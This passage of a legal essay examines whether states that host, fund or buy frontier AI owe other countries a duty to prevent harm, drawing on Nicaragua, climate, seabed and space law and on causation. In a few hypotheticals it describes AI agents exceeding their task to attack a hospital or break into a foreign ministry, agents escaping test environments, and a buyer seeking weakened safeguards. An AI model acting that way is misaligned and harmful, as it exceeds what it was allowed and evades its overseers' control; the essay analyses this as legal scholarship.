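The United States can point to many steps it has taken as evidence of due diligence. It reviews frontier models before release and has restricted some of them, and three of its states have binding laws. When its companies found a danger to the world's encryption, it issued a public warning and advice. No agreed international standard prescribes a better system, and due diligence does not require a particular form of law. The Court left states some choice in how to act even on climate change, where the science was far more settled. The government could also argue that its secrecy protects tests that developers or attackers might otherwise learn to defeat.

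Much of this defence depends on evidence that only the government has. If it is testing models thoroughly under the framework, as it may be, outsiders would be wrong to criticise the substance of its work. But a voluntary process gives the government little to enforce, and the June intervention relied on a law designed for exports. The United States has the greatest capacity of any host state and some of the most capable models, and it knows about the failures of control in July. Those facts require more care from it than from any other country under the American definition of due diligence in the *Alabama* case.

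An exposed state has a stronger complaint about procedure than about substance. As in *Pulp Mills*, it could object to missing notice without proving that American tests were inadequate. Uruguay's duty to notify came from a treaty, though, and under customary law the Court has made that duty depend on the circumstances. But if the duty of prevention covers AI, the circumstances seem to call for notice. The risk is serious, foreign governments need information to prepare for it, and the United States has published neither the framework nor a general account of what it tests for. Sending every foreign ministry an unclassified summary, with an address for questions, would take little effort and resolve much of the complaint.

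## How paying for an activity counts in international law

Claim 4 is that paying for frontier AI brings a state under the duty of prevention, or raises the level of care it owes. The no-harm rule depends on territory, jurisdiction or control, and payment alone gives a government none of these. If the Pentagon hired a laboratory in Toronto, Canada would still be the state that could inspect or close it. To rely on the funding, a state exposed to the risk must therefore find another rule that gives the funding legal weight.

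### When a company's acts become the state's

The exposed state's task would be easiest if the developer's acts counted as the funding government's own. The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, which are separate from its articles on hazardous activities, set out the tests for this.

Under Article 4, whatever a state's organs do in their official capacity counts as the state's act. This includes commercial dealings, so a ministry acts for the state when it signs or breaks a contract (International Law Commission, 2007). When the Pentagon orders a frontier model, the order is an act of the United States. If soldiers then use the model to choose targets, that is also an act of the United States. But a company does not become an organ of the state by selling to it, so a different test applies to the developer's own conduct.

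Article 5 covers private bodies that exercise governmental powers under the state's law. In one of the Commission's examples, a railway company has police powers, and its policing counts as the state's conduct but its ticket sales do not. A frontier developer would come under Article 5 if a statute authorised it to decide visa applications with its model, but only for those decisions. The article would not cover training models or selling access to them, even to an army, because these are ordinary business activities.

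Government contracts are more likely to come under Article 8, which covers companies that act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The instructions, direction or control must relate to the act that caused the harm. If the Pentagon told a contractor to break into a foreign power company's systems with AI agents, the break-in would be an act of the United States even if no official took part. If the same contractor released a model to the public a month later and terrorists misused it, the release would be the company's act.

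It is harder to decide whether a state is responsible when AI agents exceed their task. Suppose a government department lawfully hires a company to test the department's networks, and the company's agents go on to attack a hospital abroad. The International Law Commission wrote that a state which gives lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that someone will carry them out unlawfully. But if the state had effective control of the operation, the attack counts as the state's own act even if the agents ignored particular instructions. A court would have to determine who was supervising the agents, and how closely.

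Under Article 11, a state can also adopt private conduct afterwards. In November 1979, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice held that Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect the embassy, but that the occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved it and decided to prolong it. According to the Commission, approval is not normally enough, because the state must treat the conduct as its own. A president who praised a new model would not adopt everything the model did. But if a company's agents broke into a foreign ministry without orders, and the government decided to keep the access and read the ministry's mail, it would adopt the intrusion as its own.

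### Paying the contras

The leading case on funding arose from the United States' financing of the contras, rebels who were fighting the Sandinista government of Nicaragua, in the early 1980s. Nicaragua told the International Court of Justice that the contras were mercenaries whom the United States had recruited, organised, paid and commanded. If so, their killings and kidnappings of civilians would count as acts of the United States.

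In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the contra rebels in Nicaragua just because it had helped to finance, train and equip them, choose their targets and plan their operations. That role was not enough, "even if preponderant or decisive". Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed the abuses.

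Thirteen years later, in the *Tadić* case, judges at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, "overall control". They were deciding whether the war in Bosnia was international, which is a different question from state responsibility. Even their test required more than "mere financing and equipping", since the state also had to help plan and supervise military operations. Frontier developers depend on the Pentagon far less than the contras depended on the United States, so it is very hard to see how Pentagon contracts alone could make the developers' acts attributable to the United States.

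The Court also held that the United States had itself breached the rule against intervening in another state's affairs by funding, training, arming and supplying the contras. The judges considered the money separately and found that merely supplying funds was not a use of force but was "undoubtedly an act of intervention". A state can therefore break international law by paying a group even when the group's acts are not legally attributed to it.

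The Nicaragua ruling offers limited help to a state exposed to AI risk, because the payments broke a specific rule, the one against intervention. The United States meant to coerce Nicaragua on matters that Nicaragua was entitled to decide for itself, and it paid people who were trying to overthrow the government. A health ministry that buys a chatbot is not trying to coerce Kenya or overthrow its government. The Court added that purely humanitarian aid would have been lawful if the United States had given it without discrimination. It also did not find that the United States intervened unlawfully when it ended economic aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo. Governments are largely free to fund an activity, or stop funding it, unless a rule forbids it, and the rule against intervention will seldom forbid paying for AI.

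Another part of the case is closer to the dispute over AI contracts. In 1983 the CIA gave the contras a manual on psychological warfare. It advised them on how to "neutralize" judges and officials, and discussed when they might have to shoot civilians leaving a town. Edgar Chamorro, a former contra leader, said he replaced some of the worst pages before about 2,000 copies went out. A congressional committee blamed negligence and poor supervision at the CIA. The Court held that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by distributing the manual, although any violations were the contras' own acts.

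A buyer that asks for something dangerous, such as the "minimal refusal rates" that the Pentagon proposed to OpenAI, is in a similar position. If a government persuaded a developer to weaken a safeguard, and an attacker then used the weakened model to kill people abroad, the exposed state could complain about the request itself. It would not have to prove that the government controlled the company. The Court could rely on a duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law, but no treaty protects the safeguards of AI models, so the complaint would have to rest on the duty of prevention. That makes it much stronger against a host state than against a foreign customer.

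### Why funding a company is not complicity

A funding state might still be an accomplice. Under Article 16, a state is responsible if it aids or assists another state in committing an internationally wrongful act, knows the circumstances, and would itself have broken the law by doing the same thing. The International Law Commission added in its commentary that the state must give the aid with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. The aid must contribute significantly to the act but need not be essential.

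Money can count as aid, since the Commission gives "financing the activity in question" as an example. In 1984 Iran protested that British financial and military aid, allegedly including chemical weapons, was helping Iraq commit aggression. Britain denied having or supplying such weapons.

Paying a developer falls outside Article 16 because the article concerns aid to "another State". It is limited in this way because the obligations in question bind states. A company that recklessly releases a dangerous model may break its own country's law without committing an internationally wrongful act, in which case its funder has no such act to assist.

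States can close this gap by treaty. The parties to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions promised never to assist "anyone", including companies, in activities the treaty forbids, such as making the weapons. Ireland and New Zealand have since restricted investment in the manufacturers. No treaty does the same for frontier AI, and such a treaty would first have to define which AI work is unlawful.

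Article 16 could apply if one government helped pay for another's AI programme. Suppose a rich state covers half the cost of its neighbour's national laboratory, and the neighbour never tests the laboratory's models for biological dangers. The neighbour may be breaching its duty to people abroad. But the Commission wrote that a state giving financial aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will use it unlawfully. The rich state would be responsible only if its officials knew the tests were not being done and meant to help the neighbour avoid them, for instance by offering extra money to finish a model before it could be tested. Few officials would intend this, and there would rarely be written evidence of it.

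In July 2026 Oyarzábal asked for more work on whether due diligence bears on Article 16, a question he said matters directly for arms transfers. If it does, a donor might have to find out beforehand what the recipient is likely to do, and could not defend itself by saying it had not been told. The Commission has not taken a position.

### Fossil fuel subsidies

Attribution and complicity both start from someone else's conduct. A state exposed to the risk may have a stronger case under areas of law where a government's support for an activity matters in its own right. The International Court of Justice addressed one such area in its 2025 climate opinion.

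The Court first had to decide which conduct its opinion covered. According to the United Nations text, it included all state actions and omissions that lead to climate harm through emissions, not only conduct that directly produces greenhouse gases. It found support in participants' answers to a judge's question. Most who answered thought that states' obligations also extended to producing, licensing and subsidising fossil fuels.

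The Court later addressed money more directly, saying that a state's failure to take appropriate action to protect the climate, including through "the provision of fossil fuel subsidies", may be an internationally wrongful act. The judges explained that the wrongful act is the breach of a duty to protect the climate, not the emissions themselves. A government therefore answers for its own conduct, including its subsidies to a coal company and any failure to regulate that company, even if the company's emissions do not count as the government's.

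A court would assess a fossil fuel subsidy as part of a state's conduct, but the subsidy is not automatically unlawful. The Court wrote "may", so a government that subsidised heating oil for poor households while cutting emissions quickly everywhere else could argue that its action as a whole was appropriate. Under the same approach to AI, a host state could not present its safety tests as its policy and its spending as a separate matter. If the United States tested models carefully but paid developers to release them before the tests were complete, the payments would count against it.

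The comparison with coal is imperfect because burning coal always releases carbon dioxide, whereas most uses of a frontier model harm nobody. A grant of computing time is more like a subsidy for a chemical plant, where the danger depends heavily on how the plant operates. The terms of an AI grant may therefore matter more than its size. If a government pays for more computing power and requires tests for biological dangers before release, it may leave other countries safer than if the developer had found the money elsewhere. The same grant would be much harder to defend if it came without conditions.

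The law on foreign subsidies is even less certain. The Court placed no territorial limit on its inquiry, and a subsidy is the paying state's own action wherever the recipient works. But in discussing private companies, the Court referred to those within a state's "jurisdiction or effective control". It did not say whether a state that helps to pay for a coal mine abroad must see that the mine operates properly. The opinion could be used to argue that Singapore must supervise Anthropic, but it contains no holding on the point.

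### Sponsoring a seabed miner

The concept of support is more developed in the law of deep-sea mining. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction are the common heritage of mankind. A private company may explore for them only if it has a contract with the International Seabed Authority and a state to sponsor it. Nauru, a small Pacific island, had sponsored a company and feared that an accident would cost more than it could pay, so it proposed asking for an advisory opinion on what sponsors owe.

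The request went to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The chamber's answer, its first decision, was unanimous, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011).

ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011) explains that a state may sponsor a company only if the company has that state's nationality or is under the effective control of the state or its nationals. The state must also deliberately choose to sponsor the company, and the convention does not oblige any state to do so.

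A state that sponsors a company has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company follows the rules. The judges read this as a duty of due diligence. They described it as a middle course between making the state liable for every violation by a private company, which would be unreasonable, and saying only that private conduct is not the state's, which would be unsatisfactory. The duty requires more care for mining than for exploration, and more for exploration than for prospecting.

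The sponsor also has duties of its own, such as taking a precautionary approach, applying the best environmental practices and making sure that victims of pollution can seek compensation in its courts. But it is not liable for damage caused by the company's violations if it has adopted laws and administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for making the company comply.

The opinion is good authority for the view that choosing to support a private activity can add to a state's obligations, because the judges treated the decision to sponsor as something beyond nationality and control. But sponsorship is a form of legal approval that need not involve money, and a foreign state bank could finance a miner's whole expedition without becoming a sponsor. A mining company also cannot begin work without a sponsor, which gives the state a veto, whereas an AI developer does not need a government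 as a customer before it may train a model.

A government does something like sponsoring AI when it picks a developer for a national project and gives it land, electricity and computing time, but not when it buys software for its offices. The states behind a European AI gigafactory would fit this description of a sponsor fairly well. If an operator they had chosen trained a dangerous model there, they could hardly describe the project as purely private.

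The chamber also refused to hold developing countries to a lower standard, because companies would then look for sponsors "of convenience". The same could happen in AI if a developer moved to a country that offered cheap power and no oversight. Still, the sponsors' obligations come from a treaty they chose to join. A court would need a basis in customary law to apply a comparable duty to a government that had chosen an AI developer. The duty of prevention could provide that basis for a host state.

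### Buying a rocket launch

The 1972 Space Liability Convention comes closest to making a customer liable for the risks of what it buys. It defines a "launching state" as one that launches a space object, "procures" its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. Each launching state is liable for damage the object causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault.

In August 2022, SpaceX launched the lunar orbiter Danuri from Florida for South Korea's national space institute, which had bought the launch. If the rocket had fallen on a town in another country that had joined the Space Liability Convention, that country could have claimed the full loss from either South Korea, because it procured the launch, or the United States, because the rocket took off from its territory. South Korea could not have avoided the claim by showing that it had no control over SpaceX's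 engineers.

States have little experience of such claims. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over north-western Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. Canada spent almost C$14 million finding and cleaning up the debris, and claimed about C$6 million from the Soviet Union. In 1981 the two governments settled for C$3 million, with no admission of liability. The Soviet Union had launched the satellite itself, so the claim did not depend on what it means to "procure" a launch.

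Canada relied on the convention, but it also argued that absolute liability was a general principle of law for activities with a high degree of risk. If so, the principle might cover frontier AI without any treaty. The settlement gives this argument little support, because it was for half of what Canada claimed and included no admission of liability. States have since continued to create liability without fault by treaty, one dangerous activity at a time, which would be unnecessary if a general principle already imposed it.

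The convention is more useful for distinguishing between kinds of payment. South Korea's institute ordered a particular launch for its own spacecraft. A ministry that buys photographs from a satellite company has not procured a launch, and neither has a government that owns some shares in a rocket maker. In AI, commissioning a new model resembles ordering a launch, subscribing to a chatbot resembles buying photographs, and Temasek's stake in Anthropic resembles owning shares in the rocket maker.

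A treaty on AI could adopt these distinctions, but it would need to define "procure". The space convention does not define the word, and lawyers disagree about whether a state procures a launch when one of its private companies buys it. The question would come up much more often in AI. A launch usually has few customers, but a frontier model builds on earlier models, and its developer may have funded it with money from thousands of clients and investors.

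### Four combinations of hosting and funding

The United States hosts OpenAI and buys from it. If the duty of prevention covers AI, the United States is bound by it just by hosting the company. A court would then examine the purchases too, as it would examine subsidies under the climate opinion. The purchases also make the government directly answerable for anything it asks the company to build or remove, and for what its staff do with the product.

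When the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with another supplier, the company went on training models in San Francisco, so the switch did nothing to reduce the danger to people abroad. The government lost whatever information and influence the contract had provided, but it kept its power to regulate, as the export controls in June showed. Its basic duty as host state did not change, and a host state that has never bought a model owes the same duty.

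A government that buys from a laboratory abroad is harder to classify because its duties depend on what it buys. If Denmark buys subscriptions for its civil servants from a Californian company, it should not acquire a duty to supervise the company. Otherwise, a state could become answerable for another country's biosecurity by buying a few chatbot licences. If Denmark obtains a copy of the model and runs it in Copenhagen, it hosts that copy, and the ordinary rule applies. If Danish soldiers operate the model on rented servers in Virginia, their use of it is Denmark's own conduct under Article 4.

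Suppose instead that Denmark commissions a model for finding weaknesses in foreign power grids from a company that does all the work in California, where Denmark has neither territory nor jurisdiction. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that state responsibility can arise before anyone deploys a system, when a state develops or acquires it. On this view, a state must ensure that developers design military AI to comply with the state's international obligations. Denmark would then have to consider the safety of the model it ordered, and might, for instance, require the company to protect it against theft. It would not have to supervise the company's other products.

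That limit seems sensible, but it goes further than any decided case on the no-harm rule, though the law could move towards it. Oyarzábal asked the International Law Commission to consider whether due diligence concerns territory and relations between neighbours, or more broadly how states should conduct themselves. He pointed out that a 2025 resolution of the Institut de Droit International, a private body of international lawyers, discusses due diligence and sovereignty without mentioning territory or borders. If the Commission chose the broader view, Denmark might have to exercise due diligence wherever its contractors worked.

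A sovereign fund has the weakest connection to what a developer does. Singapore owns Temasek, but the International Law Commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless it exercises governmental authority or the state uses its ownership to bring about a particular result. In one of the Commission's examples, a state-owned Iranian oil company seized property, and the tribunal did not treat the seizure as Iran's act because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. Temasek says that the government plays no part in its investment decisions. If that is right, even the purchase of Anthropic shares may not be an act of Singapore, whereas a purchase by the finance ministry would be.

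Even if Temasek's purchase were attributed to Singapore, Singapore would have money in Anthropic's work without control over it, because the company's planned share structure leaves outside investors little power. Under present law, Singapore probably owes other states nothing on account of the stake. If a government held most of the votes in a developer and used them to order the release of an untested model, the release could be the state's own act under Article 8. Even without such an order, effective control of the developer might bring the state under the duty of prevention. The law of seabed mining gives some support to this, because a state that effectively controls a mining company, or whose nationals do, must sponsor it alongside the company's state of nationality.

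### Whether a buyer should do more because it is a buyer

Courts judge due diligence partly by what a state could have done and what it ought to have known, and a contract can expand both. A government can make payment depend on a safety test, or reserve the right to see the results before anyone else does. Under the information-sharing terms of the Pentagon's frontier agreements, American officials may learn things about the developers' models that no other government can. If a developer tells them that its agents keep escaping from test environments, the United States cannot later claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

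A contract lets a host state require tests sooner than it could by law. A department can put a testing clause into its next contract within weeks, while legislation is slow and may not have a majority. Legislation does reach further, since Congress can require tests from every developer in the country, including those that sell nothing to the government. But a department's failure to include a testing clause is easier to criticise than the absence of a statute, because the clause would have taken little effort and the officials responsible needed nobody else's vote.

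A state may also learn little about a model's dangers by buying it. A team that uses a model to plan fuel deliveries may never discover whether it can help to design a virus. This is a good defence, since a state should not have to answer for knowledge that its contracts were unlikely to produce. If the project is secret, the team may not be allowed to tell the regulator what it does discover. That is a weaker defence, because the Commission wrote that a state cannot escape responsibility "by a mere process of internal subdivision". The Pentagon and the Commerce Department are both part of the United States, which can hardly excuse itself to another country, such as Kenya, on the ground that they did not share information.

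A buyer may also have less influence than the size of its contract suggests. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business rather than accept the government's terms of use, and a company with enough other customers could likewise refuse a demand for more safety. A buyer that asked for a reasonable safeguard and was refused would at least have made an effort, which due diligence requires. If the buyer was also the host state, it would still have to consider using its public powers.

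The most serious objection to attaching new duties to every purchase of a model is that a careful government might decide not to buy, leaving developers with customers who care less about safety. This is a minor problem for a host state, because it has the basic duty whether it buys or not. But a foreign government could avoid the duty altogether by staying out of the market, so the rule would tend to drive away the foreign customers most likely to insist on tests. It would be better to hold a foreign buyer responsible for what it orders and how it uses the product, and to treat a host state's contracts as raising the care that it already owes.

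Suppose Danish officials learn through a contract that an American company's model can disable hospital equipment, and the company asks them to keep quiet. Albania's duty to warn ships concerned mines in its own waters, whereas this model is not in Denmark. However, one ground for that duty, "elementary considerations of humanity", is not obviously limited to a state's own territory. No court has used it to make a customer warn other countries about its supplier. But Denmark could easily warn the countries at risk, and a confidentiality clause would be a poor reason not to when patients could die.

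## Small shares, rival states and causation

A government that buys frontier AI might accept that it owes people abroad some care, but argue that its purchases make no difference because they provide only a few per cent of the developer's revenue. It might add that if it stopped buying, other customers would take its place, or a rival state would build equally dangerous models with less care.

The strength of this defence depends on the accusation. An exposed state might claim that the government breached a duty, that its conduct caused harm, or that it owes a particular sum in reparation. A weak causal link is a serious problem for a claim for reparation, but a state can breach a duty without causing any harm.

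### Breaching a duty without causing harm

In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice held that a state can be responsible for breaking an obligation even if nobody suffers any damage. An injured state has to prove causation only when it claims reparation.

The Court had applied this distinction in 2007, in its judgment on the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys. The judges held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide, because it had influence over those forces and could not show that it had tried to restrain them. They said the breach did not depend on whether Serbia's efforts would have succeeded, partly because several states together might have achieved what one could not. But they awarded Bosnia no financial compensation, because nobody had proved that Serbian pressure would have prevented the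 killings.

By the same reasoning, a host state that never tested a dangerous model could not avoid a finding of breach by arguing that the attackers would have found another model. The argument still has some force, because due diligence requires only reasonable measures, which excludes those that would obviously achieve nothing. If cancelling a ministry's 200 chatbot subscriptions would make nobody safer, a court would be unlikely to find that due diligence required it.

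### Harm with many contributors

The Court also held in the climate opinion that a risk of significant harm can arise from the combined acts of many states and companies, even if it is difficult to identify any one state's share. A state can therefore have a duty of prevention for an activity that is insignificant in isolation, and states must assess the cumulative effects of their current and planned activities. Suppose that twenty governments each pay for a twentieth of a computing centre for training very large models. If this rule extends to AI, each government would have to assess its payment together with the other nineteen.

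The Court said that an injured state must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its injury. The judges thought this standard flexible enough for climate change, where the link is "more tenuous" than for local pollution but not impossible to establish. They rejected both the argument by some participants that nobody could prove causation for something so diffuse and the argument by others that the Court should presume it.

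In a climate case, a court first asks whether climate change caused a particular event or trend, such as a drought, and then how much of the damage it can attribute to a particular state. After an epidemic, investigators would similarly have to establish that an AI model had helped someone make the virus, perhaps from records of that person's conversations with it. They would then have to connect the model's release or misuse to something a government had wrongly done or failed to do.

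That second stage would be harder for AI than for climate change. The Court noted that scientists can calculate each state's total contribution to emissions, and a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same warming effect whoever emits it. But a dollar paid to an AI developer may fund a larger model, a safety test or office rent, which affect the risk differently. A court therefore could not infer that a government contributed 3 per cent of the danger from the fact that it supplied 3 per cent of the developer's revenue.

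The involvement of several states does not defeat a claim. The Court cited its 2022 judgment on Uganda's part in the war in the Congo, which allows judges to allocate responsibility for an injury among the states that caused it. An injured state can also pursue only one of the responsible states. If American and Chinese failures both contributed to a catastrophe in Kenya, the United States could not defeat Kenya's claim by pointing out that China was not a party to the case.

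Causation is also harder to establish when someone else decides to misuse the model. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, distinguishes factual causation, where the harm would not have occurred "but for" the conduct, from legal causation, where the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. He argues that a state which deploys AI in cyber operations cannot treat well-documented methods of attacking such systems as unforeseeable, and that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the causal chain. By analogy, a host state that had read test results showing that a model could help novices make a virus could not call that misuse unforeseeable. A foreign government that had bought the same model for its tax office would have a better case against responsibility, since its payment was only a remote cause of the harm.

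### Whether a small contribution can be wrong

The "but for" test gives strange results when each of several people does enough to cause the same harm alone. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, each with a shot that would have killed him on its own. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. If two governments each paid enough to complete a reckless project, neither could excuse itself by pointing to the other's payment.

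He also rejected the idea that each contributor is responsible for an equal share of the result. Suppose four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners, and four have already volunteered. A fifth person who joined them would have a "share" of twenty lives but would save nobody. If that person could save ten people elsewhere, they should do that instead. Responsibility depends on how a contribution would change the outcome, so a government that supplies 3 per cent of a developer's revenue is not automatically answerable for 3 per cent of the harm.

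Parfit later changed his mind about sets of acts. In the rough draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) concluded that people never need to appeal to the effects of what they do together. Each person should consider the expected effects of their own act, including what others are likely to do. On this view, a government has to consider whether other buyers would replace it, but it cannot ignore small probabilities either. His earlier book gives the example of a nuclear engineer who ignores every one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe. If a reactor has many parts and each carries that chance every day, a catastrophe will come fairly soon.

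In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) applies similar reasoning to shopping. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales. Most customers make no difference to how many chickens a factory farm raises, but one in 25 triggers the order for a whole crate. A customer who does not know how many chickens the butcher has sold therefore causes, on average, one more chicken to suffer, just as if the butcher had ordered them one at a time.

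Critics reply that the average can mislead. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, says that some acts have no chance of making a difference and that others have a chance too small to matter in practice. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, also argues against Kagan's approach. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses Budolfson's point that a buyer may know of buffers in the supply chain that make the triggering sale much less likely than the average suggests. A developer with billions of dollars in the bank has such a buffer and might not change its training plans if it lost a small contract.

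Other people's conduct can also make a threshold irrelevant. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, considers a car trip that pushes emissions past a dangerous level. Because so many other people drive, emissions would have passed that level a fraction of a second later without that trip. She concludes that a single trip has only an extremely small chance of making climate harm worse. Delay is more valuable in AI, because a government's purchase is much larger than a car trip and even a few extra weeks might let testers find a flaw before release.

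Saying that a buyer should refuse just to avoid taking part does not help. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) describes people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart for thousands of thirsty men. Telling one of them to "do your part" assumes that the pint would help, which is what that person doubts. Nefsky's solution is that an act can help to bring about a result without making the difference by itself. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that this solution fails by Nefsky's own standards.

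Governments can avoid much of this dispute because they place large orders, often know how a supplier will respond, and can ask if they don't. An official who has never tried to find out whether a contract will speed up a dangerous project therefore lacks the excuse of a shopper, who can only guess whether buying one chicken affects how many are raised.

### A customer with 3 per cent of the revenue

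All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has revenue of $10 billion a year, of which one government supplies $300 million, or 3 per cent. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the developer's work causes a catastrophe that kills 10 million people abroad, an average of 10,000 deaths a year.

The effect of ending the purchases depends on how much of the lost revenue other buyers replace and how much the risk changes with revenue. In the middle column of the table, losing 1 per cent of revenue reduces the risk by 1 per cent. In the right-hand column, the same loss reduces the risk by 3 per cent, because extra revenue speeds up development and leaves less time for testing.

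| Lost revenue that other buyers replace | Deaths avoided a year, on average, if risk follows revenue | Deaths avoided a year, on average, if money also speeds up development |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 900 |
| 90 per cent | 30 | 90 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

Simply dividing by shares would attribute 300 deaths to the government in all six cases, which is right in only one. The figure of 30 means that the purchases add 3 in a million to the yearly chance of 10 million deaths, not that 30 people die each year.

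Now suppose that the purchases are worth $100 million a year more to the government than the best alternative. If it values a foreign life at $10 million, roughly the figure that American regulators use for an American one, this benefit outweighs ten deaths. The purchases would then be worthwhile only if other buyers would replace at least about 97 per cent of the revenue lost if the government stopped buying, or about 99 per cent if the money also speeds up development. The government therefore has to show that nearly all of its money would be replaced, not just most of it.

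But leaving could also make matters worse. If the government moved its $300 million to a developer whose work was twice as dangerous per dollar, and nobody replaced the money at the old one, the average number of deaths caused by the old developer's work would fall by 300, while the average caused by the new developer's work would rise by 600.

The government could also stay and demand better tests. If the tests would cut the risk by 5 per cent and the demand had a one-in-five chance of success, making it would avoid 100 deaths on average, compared with 30 if the government left and other buyers replaced 90 per cent of the lost revenue. But a developer with other buyers waiting has less reason to agree.

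If a state stops buying from one of the largest AI developers, other customers seem likely to replace the lost revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew enormously in the months after the Pentagon blacklisted it, so losing that customer can hardly have slowed it much. Replacement is less likely for a specialised product. If a defence ministry commissions a model for disabling power grids and then cancels the order, the developer may have no other lawful customer.

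### What a government supplies besides money

A government can influence AI development well beyond its share of revenue, for example by buying a product before anyone else wants it. In 1962 the US government bought practically all the integrated circuits that American firms made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft, and the industry learned to make the chips more cheaply by filling those orders. Frontier AI developers already have a huge private market, so early government demand matters less for a general chatbot, but it could matter much more for a new military use.

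A government contract may also persuade other customers that a model is reliable, just as Anthropic feared that the Pentagon's blacklisting would drive other firms away. Counting only the government's own payments would leave out that effect.

Governments also control secure environments that a private customer cannot offer, such as the Pentagon's classified networks. Running a model in one could reduce the risk to people abroad by making the model harder to steal, but it could also increase that risk by preventing outside researchers from checking the model for faults.

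The argument that another customer would have replaced the government's money is weakest when the government asks for fewer safeguards. Another customer might well supply the same $300 million without wanting a model that seldom refuses requests. If the developer weakens the model only because the government asked, the government caused that change, whether or not there were other buyers. The danger to other countries would still depend on whether the weaker version stayed on secure machines or affected the public model too.

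### If a less careful state would lead

The argument from international rivalry is more serious, because it claims that stopping would harm the very people whom the duty protects. In its strongest form, it has four premises:

1. If the government stops funding frontier AI, or slows it down, a rival state will take the lead.
2. The rival will take less care, or will use its lead to threaten others.
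3. This will add more danger than the government removes by stopping.
4. No other policy, such as funding with strict conditions or an agreement with the rival, would leave people safer.

If all four are true, Kenya should want the more careful state to continue. It is also reasonable to fear that a rival will exploit restraint. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that banned them, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

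Governments have also badly misjudged races with rival states. In the late 1950s, American officials and politicians feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had reduced the estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and the United States was ahead.

A government that relies on the argument should therefore have evidence for each premise. It needs to estimate the rival's progress and how much its own funding affects the lead. If the rival advances mainly by copying the leader, slowing the leader could slow the rival too. The government also needs to compare the two countries' safety rules and testing, since a rival government's hostility is not evidence that its developers test less. For the fourth premise, it should be able to say what agreement it proposed and how the rival responded.

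The race argument also conflicts with the claim that a government's purchases are too small to matter. Purchases too small to increase the danger are probably also too small to keep the country ahead. A government could argue that its classified work matters for the race while its office software does not, but then it should defend the two kinds of purchase separately.

Each side can make the argument about the other. If officials in Washington and Beijing each believe the other would be less careful, both will go faster, and people in Nairobi may face more danger than if both had slowed down. Parfit saw a similar problem in the spread of nuclear weapons and thought it would be hard to solve without a world government. One solution he considered was a conditional agreement, in which each party promises restraint if the others do the same. For AI, each side would also need a way to check that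 the other was keeping its promise.

Even if the race argument is convincing, a state still has a duty of care. The argument is a reason to keep developing AI, but not to skip a test for biological dangers or leave a model easy to steal. A stolen model would help the rival catch up, so good security also helps the state keep its lead. Suppose a country is eight months ahead and a thorough set of tests takes one month. It can run the tests and still lead by seven months. If it were only two weeks ahead, running all the tests could lose it the lead, and it might reasonably satisfy its duty of care with shorter tests and tighter limits on who could use the model.

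The law of state responsibility also makes a complete excuse difficult. A state can plead necessity only if breaching its obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if the breach does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation. Their survival is plainly such an interest. A state may sometimes suspend its obligations in response to another state's breach, but only those it owes to the state at fault, so Chinese recklessness would not release the United States from a duty to Kenya.

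### The Dutch answer in Urgenda

The Dutch Supreme Court answered similar arguments about climate change in *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019). Urgenda, an environmental foundation, wanted the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions faster. The courts ordered a cut of at least 25 per cent from the 1990 level by the end of 2020. Because Urgenda sought an order rather than damages, it did not have to trace any particular injury to Dutch emissions.

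The Dutch government argued that the country's share of world emissions was very small and that it could not solve the problem alone. It also predicted that others would undo its efforts. A cut in the Netherlands would leave room under the European system of tradable emission permits for other countries to emit more, which the government called a "waterbed effect", and companies might move to places with weaker rules.

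The appeal court rejected both predictions. It would not assume that other European states would do less than the Netherlands, and it found that the government had not substantiated the risk of companies moving. The Dutch Supreme Court agreed that the country had to do "its part". It reasoned that any state could easily evade its responsibility if it could rely on its small share or on other states' failures, and that ruling out these excuses gave the best chance that all states would contribute.

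The same reasoning applies well to funding AI, because every customer of a large developer could say it supplied only a little of the money. The appeal court's demand for evidence is also a good model for judging a government's claim that another funder would replace it or that rival states would keep racing anyway. The government should have to support such a prediction, since it usually has better information than the people exposed to the risk.

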